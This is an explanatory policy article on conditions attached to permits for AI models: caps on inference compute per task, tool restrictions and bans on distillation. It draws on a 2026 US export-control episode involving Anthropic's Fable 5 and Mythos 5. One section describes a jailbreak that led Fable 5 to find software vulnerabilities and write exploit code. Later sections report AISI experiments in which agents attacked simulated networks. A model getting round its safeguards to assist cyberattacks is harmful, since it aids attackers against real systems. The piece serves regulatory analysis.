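# Permit conditions on inference compute, tool access and training on model outputs

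## Why a permit for a trained model may need conditions on its use

A permit for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an authorization from a government or treaty body to train, hold, run or export that model. A permit condition is a binding limit on what the holder may do with the model, and a holder who breaches it can lose the permit. Proposals for regulating advanced AI focus mostly on training. Three kinds of condition would govern the model's use after training: caps on the computation used to run it, restrictions on the tools people connect to it, and bans on using its outputs to train other models. No known regime combines all three, but the arguments for them rely on the same few technical facts.

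### Training, inference, tools and distillation

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. During training, which takes weeks or months, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the program and adjusts the parameters until the predictions are good. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. The model reads and writes in tokens, each a short word or part of one, and it uses its parameters again for every token it writes. More inference can improve an answer, because the model can work through a problem at length before it replies, or produce many candidate answers from which a program picks the best.

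Engineers measure training and inference in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives rough figures for a model in the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023: a trillion parameters, ten trillion tokens of training text and a thousand tokens per answer. Ignoring constant factors, training takes the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, or 10²⁵ FLOP. One answer takes the number of parameters times the number of answer tokens, or 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is a ten-billionth as much. Someone who uses ten thousand times the usual compute on a single hard question still uses only a millionth of the training compute. But a company that answers more than ten billion questions uses more compute on inference than it did on training.

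A tool is anything outside the model that it can use, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or laboratory equipment. A program called a scaffold passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. When this exchange repeats for many steps towards a goal with little human supervision, developers call the whole system an agent.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer asks the teacher many questions, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less computation than it took to train the teacher.

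### How permit systems sort models

A regulator can decide how much scrutiny a model deserves by measuring the compute used to train it or by testing what it does. The compute figure is available earlier. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even after release, so they use compute as a proxy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order. Neither is a permit system, but designers of permit systems have borrowed the use of compute thresholds.

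*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for international agreements that had appeared since 2023 and found that most set a threshold of this kind, somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Some add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. One draft, by Tolga Bilge, also has a threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above which nobody could build models.

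Tests come later, under what Belfield calls "release gate regulation". A regulator would decide on independent evidence whether to authorize deployment of a high-risk model, and could first demand more tests or safeguards. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines a tier as a category of expected harm that fixes in advance which safeguards and responses apply. One recent proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), estimates capability from training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. It then puts the system in the highest tier indicated by capability or any of three other criteria. Training compute sets only a minimum tier in this proposal, because better algorithms keep weakening the link between compute and capability.

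Some schemes set separate requirements for deployment. The Future of Life Institute's scheme (2025) requires registration and advance approval of a safety plan for training, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) for deployment. The compute thresholds that governments have adopted go less far. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

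### The argument for conditions

The case for conditions on use runs as follows.

1. A permit places a model in a tier on the strength of its training compute or of tests.
2. What people can do with the model also depends on how much inference compute they spend and which tools they connect, and they can use its outputs to build further models.
3. A permit with no terms on inference, tools or outputs therefore authorizes more than the regulator assessed.

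The argument depends mostly on the empirical claim about inference, tools and outputs, and evidence for that claim is several years old. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques that developers apply after the initial training. They compared the techniques by converting each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer without the technique would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model with a calculator scores as well as one with five times the training compute and no calculator, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Many required fine-tuning, a short further round of training, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

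| Technique | What changed | Compute-equivalent gain | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | The model learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% of training compute |
| Verification | A second model picked the best of 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% of training compute; 200 times the inference |
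| LATS | An agent searched through many attempts, testing its own code | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times the inference |
| Orca | A small model learned from the detailed answers of larger ones | About 10 across a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% of training compute |

Making more attempts at each problem had a comparable effect. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, did better with a million attempts per problem than a 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand. The larger version had taken about a hundred times as much compute to train.

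Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they do not put much confidence in any single figure. Researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well. The Toolformer and Orca comparisons use models from different families, and a high gain sometimes means only that more training does little for that particular benchmark. The measure does not work for agents, since a bare language model of any size cannot browse the web or execute code. That last problem rather strengthens the case for taking tools seriously, because a tool can make possible a task on which the bare model would have scored zero. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first such agent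 to discover a zero-day, a software flaw previously unknown to those who could fix it.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined how inference affects regulation. Drawing on earlier estimates that a tenfold increase in inference often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute, he suggests a rule of thumb that counts each factor of ten in inference as 0.7 of a factor of ten in training. On that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with ten thousand times the normal inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. It would fall below both the European and the former American threshold, though the model it matches would be well above them. This example is an illustration that no one has measured, but Ord also reports measurements from a narrow domain. The final version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had an Elo rating (a measure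 of playing strength) of 3,055 when it chose moves without search, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far beyond any human.

Goemans and colleagues cite two more recent results, both from language models. In a 2025 experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, performed on par with OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini by using extra inference to combine its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The Qwen result is clearer evidence, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 differ in much besides the number of tokens. Both results come from benchmarks, and matching a model's benchmark scores does not mean matching it in everything a regulator might worry about.

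Ord's main reservation about inference scaling is that many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation achieves nothing until researchers find a better method. He adds that laboratories were raising the plateaus quickly: OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of ten thousand times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps unevenly, most of all where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it costs money each time. Ord infers that models which depend on heavy inference would be less attractive to thieves and less dangerous when a developer publishes their parameters, since whoever obtains them still has to pay for the computation. The expense therefore limits poorer users to some extent, but it does much less to restrain a permit holder that has its own data centres and a few tasks it cares about greatly.

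AlphaGo Zero became strong because DeepMind trained its network to imitate the network's own play with search, then added search to the improved network and repeated the cycle. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models, though he is unsure. If it does, a permit holder can turn a temporary gain from extra inference into a permanent one by training a new model on the outputs.

A permit without conditions covers more than the regulator looked at, though this doesn't show that it is dangerous. A regulator might accept that and leave a margin, such as the "safety buffer" Davidson and colleagues suggest, in which protective measures begin at a lower level of capability than the one that would cause concern. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. The width of the margin is hard to choose. Davidson and colleagues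 had too little data to tell how much several techniques together could improve a model, or whether the total improvement has a ceiling. A margin wide enough for a ten-thousandfold increase in inference would also cover a great many harmless models. With a condition on inference, the regulator does not have to guess how much people will use, because the permit fixes the amount.

### Why not simply test again?

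The main objection to conditions on use is that regulators could periodically retest permitted models instead. If new tools or cheaper computation make a model more dangerous, the next round of tests should reveal it, and the regulator can then move the model to a stricter tier without anyone having to meter ordinary use. American legislators already lean towards continuing review. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in summer 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo ongoing assessments of their safety frameworks by licensed verifiers, according to BillTrack50's summary. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in October 2026 under which independent evaluators would periodically examine laboratories and their models. Goemans and colleagues also want developers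 to reassess deployed models whenever somebody finds a new way to get more capability out of them.

But every test uses a particular compute budget and set of tools. The testers decide how many tokens the model may use on a task, how many attempts it gets and what it can connect to, so a failure shows only that the model failed under those settings. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" That question can't be answered until someone specifies the resources. If the permit lets its holder use more compute or tools than the testers did, the test covers only part of what the holder may do, however often the regulator repeats it.

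Testers can partly address this by spending heavily on each task. A public institute that does so will outspend most customers, and its results will hold for those customers without any cap. But it will not outspend a leading developer, and it cannot connect the model to assets it does not have. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for improvements that come from restricted assets such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on enhanced pathogens or specialised hardware, and they concede that the size of such gains is very hard to estimate from outside. Distillation raises a problem of timing. If a customer has already trained a student model on a permitted model's answers, moving the permitted model to a stricter tier a year later does not affect the student.

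Retesting is still necessary because better methods extract more from the same number of FLOP. A cap that was cautious when the regulator wrote it therefore becomes looser with time, and only a new test will show by how much. Weaknesses in the tests also weaken the conditions based on them, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A sensible regulator would use tests to find a tolerable compute budget and set of tools, bind the permit holder to them, and revise both after the next round of tests.

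### Threshold, condition and prohibition

A figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP can serve as a threshold, a condition or a prohibition, and debates about "compute limits" often confuse the three. A threshold determines who needs a permit or who is covered by a law. The FRONTIER Act has thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure, which an official could raise by rule, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A condition limits what a permit holder may do. For example, the essay *Keep the Future Human* describes a control built into chips that would allow a user a set amount of inference before the user needs new permission. A prohibition, such as Bilge's uppermost line, applies to everyone, and no permit lifts it while it is in force.

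Inference is hard to regulate with a compute threshold. Ord considered adding it to the training count, but noted that training thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and the amount of inference depends on how a model is used. The same model would fall under the law when its owner gives it an hour per question and outside it when its owner gives it less. He suggested as a compromise a lower training threshold for models whose developers have prepared them to benefit from heavy inference, but thought this would lose much of the simplicity that made thresholds attractive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include systems as well as models, so that a model together with its scaffold can count as the regulated object. This helps when a company sells a product in a fixed form, but less when each customer assembles a different one. A permit condition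 avoids the difficulty because it regulates use directly and applies to someone the regulator has already identified.

Conditions also give a regulator an option between allowing a model and banning it. Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model. A restriction that let the developer continue within limits would work as a condition, but one imposed during an emergency.

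### Models that already exist

The case for conditions on use is strongest for models that developers trained before a regime began. Some treaty drafts would halt larger training runs but leave today's models in service. Advance approval cannot control training that has already happened. The regulator can order such a model withdrawn or let it stay in service, and if the model stays, there is little else to decide besides the terms of use.

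The evidence for that decision is also at its weakest, because the original tests reflect the methods of their day. Davidson and colleagues expected in 2023 that minor changes might later make a model like GPT-4 or Llama 2 significantly more capable in certain areas. A halt to larger training runs would make such gains more likely, because developers who cannot build a bigger model would have a strong reason to spend on inference, tools and distillation instead.

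Goemans and colleagues observe that extra inference compute did little for earlier models and began to help once developers used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to prepare models for it. An old model that nobody retrains may therefore gain little from more inference compute. A regulator who allows such a model to stay in use has to decide whether its holder may fine-tune it, and with what. The FRONTIER Act would leave the definition of a "substantial" modification of a model to rulemaking. A rule about modifications could easily miss a larger inference budget or a new tool, because neither has to change the model's parameters.

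Permit conditions can bind only people the regulator can reach. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on inference and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. That finding applies when the company running the model cooperates and its users have modest skills. He judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running the model itself. If a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone could have a copy, and a new permit has no effect on someone who downloaded the model earlier and never applies for one.

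## What a permit condition is: the June 2026 US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, needed the US government's permission to let foreigners use its two newest models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. Officials required Anthropic to get a license, exempted some users from the requirement, and withdrew it after the company made certain promises. These steps have different legal effects, but press reports often did not distinguish between them. Nothing published shows that the government granted Anthropic a license.

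### Terms from export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license, American export law's term for a permit. If the bureau tells a manufacturer to get a license before shipping a certain machine to a certain country, that is a license requirement. Its scope is the set of items, places, people and uses it covers. In a January court filing, the Department of Justice (2026) said the factors that matter are the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the end user and the end use.

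Suppose the bureau grants the license on the condition that only one named hospital may operate the machine. The manufacturer then breaches the license if it lets anyone else operate it. The manufacturer might also promise to inspect the machine every year. That promise is an undertaking, and the manufacturer loses its license for breaking it only if the bureau has made the license depend on it. If the bureau revokes the license, the manufacturer must stop shipping because the license requirement still applies, but if the bureau withdraws the requirement, the manufacturer can ship without a license.

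### From the directive to its withdrawal

On June 2 the White House issued an executive order that invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government, which approved its release.

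On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic must apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person". He threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the term "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organizations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement applied regardless of location, so Anthropic needed a license even to give its own foreign engineers in San Francisco access to the models.

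Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide, even for the Americans whom Lutnick's letter did not cover. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship. A limit on computation would have been easier to obey in one respect, because Anthropic already meters usage for its subscription plans.

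On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria the department would use to grant a license or rescind the requirement, and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on June 26, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex or to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the annex covered around 100 organizations. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.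 Fable 5 stayed under the full requirement, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time". The change was legally an exemption from a license requirement, but it worked much like a permit with a single condition, on who the users could be.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he posted on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. An official would describe a permit that way, but Lutnick had removed a requirement and there was no license for him to approve.

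### The legal authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to tell a particular company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call the resulting notice an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the bureau can send one without the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary license application involves (S&P Global, 2026).

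The second provision concerns a specific set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that and doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as the user received no underlying technology or source code. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

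*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things such an order might control. The model's parameters fit existing law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect some employees but no ordinary customers. Individual outputs might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. Lutnick restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to bring under existing law.

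Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue that giving access to a model transfers technology because it makes distillation possible. The Review answers by comparing models with ordinary software. Engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. The analogy is imperfect, since training one model on another's answers may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. A regulator that wanted to attach conditions to the use of models would be legally safer with a statute that explicitly covered access and outputs.

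### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of June 30, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them on its own initiative, to report malicious activity, and to "work with the government on protocols" and standards for releasing models. Spencer Fane quotes the letter's final paragraph, in which the department reserves the right to reconsider and to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

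Anthropic's announcement the same day included measures that do not appear in the reported text of the letter. The main one was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for dangerous cyber tasks. Anthropic trained it to recognize the technique that had worried the government, and said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This fallback was already part of the product on June 9, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*, so the government cannot have imposed it as a term of release.

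| Measure | Status | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a license before giving foreigners access (June 12 to 30) | Legal requirement | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Detecting and addressing security risks | Undertaking in Lutnick's letter | Commerce may reimpose the license requirement |
| Working with the government on release standards | Undertaking in Lutnick's letter | Commerce may reimpose the license requirement |
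| Reporting malicious activity | Undertaking in Lutnick's letter | Commerce may reimpose the license requirement |
| New cyber classifier | Measure Anthropic developed while working with the government | None stated, though removing it could count as failing to address a risk |
| Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's own design, in place at launch | None stated |
| Government access before release | Public commitment by Anthropic | None stated, though refusal could count as failing to work on standards |

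The three undertakings are close to permit conditions, because Anthropic could lose its freedom to supply the models if it broke one. But they are weak conditions. "Work with the government on protocols" is too vague for either side to be confident about when Anthropic has breached it. The department could also reimpose the requirement without a breach if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The department seems satisfied so far. In September Lutnick told an interviewer that the company had "done what we asked", as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

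The only sanction in the letter is drastic, because it would bring back a requirement that had taken both models offline worldwide. If Anthropic reported an incident a week late, the department could impose that sanction or overlook the breach. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no proportionate remedies for a security problem in a frontier model. A permit with specific conditions could punish a smaller breach with a smaller penalty, such as a fine or a temporary reduction in what the holder may do.

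None of the published terms limited how much inference compute anyone could use, which tools they could connect, or whether they could train other models on the outputs. Anthropic did cap many subscribers' use of Fable 5 at half their weekly allowance until July 7, and charged for it separately after that, but this was a rule of its subscription plans, and users could buy more. The classifiers restrict which cyber tasks the model will help with, whatever tools the user has connected. Spencer Fane says that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed, so private limits are possible. The published terms don't address training on outputs even though Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude that same month.

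The June 26 letter could have included all three conditions. Lutnick might have allowed the listed organizations to use Mythos 5 provided they stayed under a limit on computation per task, connected it only to networks they owned, and let nobody train another model on its answers. Anthropic would have been responsible to the department for compliance, and would have had to pass the limits on to its customers and check that they kept to them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees the episode as part of a wider shift in which regulators ask who may use a model, under what conditions and for what purposes. The published terms mainly specify who may use it.

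### How serious was the jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats the remark.

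Anthropic disputed this from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the demonstration it had reviewed involved only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. After two weeks of tests, it reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

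If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. But a more persistent attacker might have got more from the same technique, since Fable 5's safeguards block access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of those abilities, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. These are the company's own tests, but the government has published none. Kessler told the committee only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested Fable 5's safeguards, old and new, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

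The dispute was partly about what should count as a failure. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a permit that treated any jailbreak as a breach would shut down every model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could set a minimum score for a breach, so that the permit holder would know in advance which jailbreaks put the permit at risk.

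### Who chooses the customers

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the request of officials. Only a small group of partners got access, and OpenAI had shared their names with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". No published letter placed OpenAI under a license requirement, so it faced no stated penalty for refusing. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then. Kessler said in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order, which suggests that refusing such a request would be risky.

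OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote in a post, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). One reply is that export control has always depended partly on who the end user is. Another is that companies do not choose customers very well by themselves. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because current export rules on AI do not cover the subsidiaries of listed companies.

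Altman's objection is much stronger against a list of names than against a rule. A hospital or a small security firm left off Lutnick's annex had no published criteria to meet and no way to apply. The department could instead have published an eligibility test, such as proof of who owns the customer, and let the companies apply it under audit. Conditions on inference, tools and outputs would require even less selection of customers, because the same limits could apply to everyone. But they could not replace selection altogether, because a hostile intelligence service might do serious damage within those limits.

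## Caps on inference per task

A per-task cap limits how much inference compute anyone may spend on one task with a permitted model. For example, a permit might bar the developer and its customers from using more than 50 million tokens on a single task. The cap would not limit the number of tasks, so a company could still serve a billion people. The aim is to keep every use of the model within the range of inference compute that the regulator has tested.

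No known law or permit contains a per-task cap. The twenty mechanisms that Ansari catalogued include limits on how quickly each customer may send requests, which the large providers already enforce, but none measures the total compute used on a task. In an example in the appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, a regulator limits inference to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but a system that stayed below that rate could still work on one problem for years.

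Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, comes closest to proposing a per-task cap. Under his proposal, a developer would tell the regulator which actions its agent may take and how many it may take in a row before a human intervenes, and give evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would allow sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 carry very little risk. Osogami would mainly count actions that affect the outside world, such as requests to other software, so reasoning between actions would not count toward the limit, however many tokens it used. He considered limiting inference compute instead and judged it insufficient, partly because it is often unclear where one run of inference ends and another begins, which is also a problem for per-task caps.

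### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Example of a cap | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 million | Providers already count them for billing | A token takes more computation on a larger model |
| FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Same unit as training thresholds | The operator has to estimate it |
| Money | $300 | Can cover several models and paid tools | Changes with prices, which the developer sets |
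| Elapsed time | 72 hours | Easy to check | Faster chips and parallel copies do more in the same time |
| Number of attempts | 10 | Directly limits retries | An attempt can be of any length |

For a single model, tokens and FLOP are nearly interchangeable. Computation roughly equals parameters times tokens, so a trillion-parameter model that processes 50 million tokens performs 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one 200,000th of what it took to train. Tokens are therefore a convenient unit for a permit that covers one named model. If the holder may pass parts of a task to other models, FLOP is the fairer measure, but the regulator then has to decide how to count operations at different numerical precisions.

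A token cap also has to specify which tokens count. Providers already report reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working and the user may never see, separately from the final answer. A cap on visible output alone would miss most of the tokens a reasoning model generates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads or writes, including its reasoning. That is the safer rule, though it gives agents high token counts because they reread much of their own history at every step.

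Limits set in units other than tokens are hard to convert into tokens. Many published tests stop a model after a certain time or number of turns (exchanges between the model and its tools), and McFadyen and colleagues had to convert those limits themselves. On one software benchmark, 250 turns came to as much as 16 million tokens. On another, 3.3 hours came to as much as 7.3 million, a figure that would change with a faster data centre. A limit on attempts is looser still, since the same researchers let a model submit up to 999 answers in what they counted as one run.

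### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Extra compute can go into one longer run or into fresh attempts at the same task, from which the user keeps the best result.

The effect of fresh attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

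1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at 35 attempts, and reaches 87% after 100.

These figures are useful only to someone who can recognize a correct answer. A hundred attempts at a task with a 2% success rate yield about two right answers, and a user who cannot tell them from the 98 wrong ones has gained almost nothing. Machines can check answers in some fields, but there is no such test for medical advice. A proof assistant is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, and a hacker can tell whether a password works by trying it.

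Independence is also a strong assumption. A 2% average might mean that the model has a 2% chance at every task, or that it always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, repeated attempts don't solve any more tasks.

Still, the formula shows that ordinary testing can miss a capability. An evaluator who makes five attempts at a task with a 2% success rate per attempt will see no success about 90% of the time and might conclude that the model can't do it, while a permit holder who makes a hundred attempts will probably succeed. A cap on the length of each run does not prevent this, so all attempts at a task have to count towards the same total. With a total of 50 million tokens and 5 million per attempt, the holder gets ten attempts and an 18% chance of at least one success.

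McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, dividing the tokens raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and ten short runs did better only when the total was close to 10 million tokens. The exam result overstates the benefit of repetition for most users, who would have no way to pick out the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with earlier work on repeated search, including a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues.

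Newer models gained less from starting over. Three of the six models in the main experiment, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Limits on the length of a run therefore matter more for these models than the formula alone implies.

### Experiments with larger budgets

The o3 results that Ord cites came from ARC Prize, whose tests are abstract puzzles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since run experiments on tasks that matter more to a regulator.

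In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company, published results on cyber tasks from models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 10 to 50 times the usual limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The samples were too small to give precise success rates.

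Because success rises with each doubling of inference, lowering a cap by a tenth or slightly exceeding it would make hardly any difference, while lowering it tenfold would remove the gains from more than three doublings. Price is a poor substitute for a cap here, because AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford.

AISI also tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One attack, called The Last Ones, involved 32 steps through a corporate network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other involved 7 steps against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones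 with fewer than 30 million tokens. This is about the best evidence there is for a per-task cap, since a limit of 10 million tokens would have stopped every model tested from finishing that attack in one run.

In the same publication, AISI estimated the length, in human expert time, of the longest narrow cyber tasks at which a leading model succeeds 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across cyber and software tasks, an agent needs thousands of tokens for what a person does in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but a regulator could use it to explain a token cap to ordinary readers as an amount of human work.

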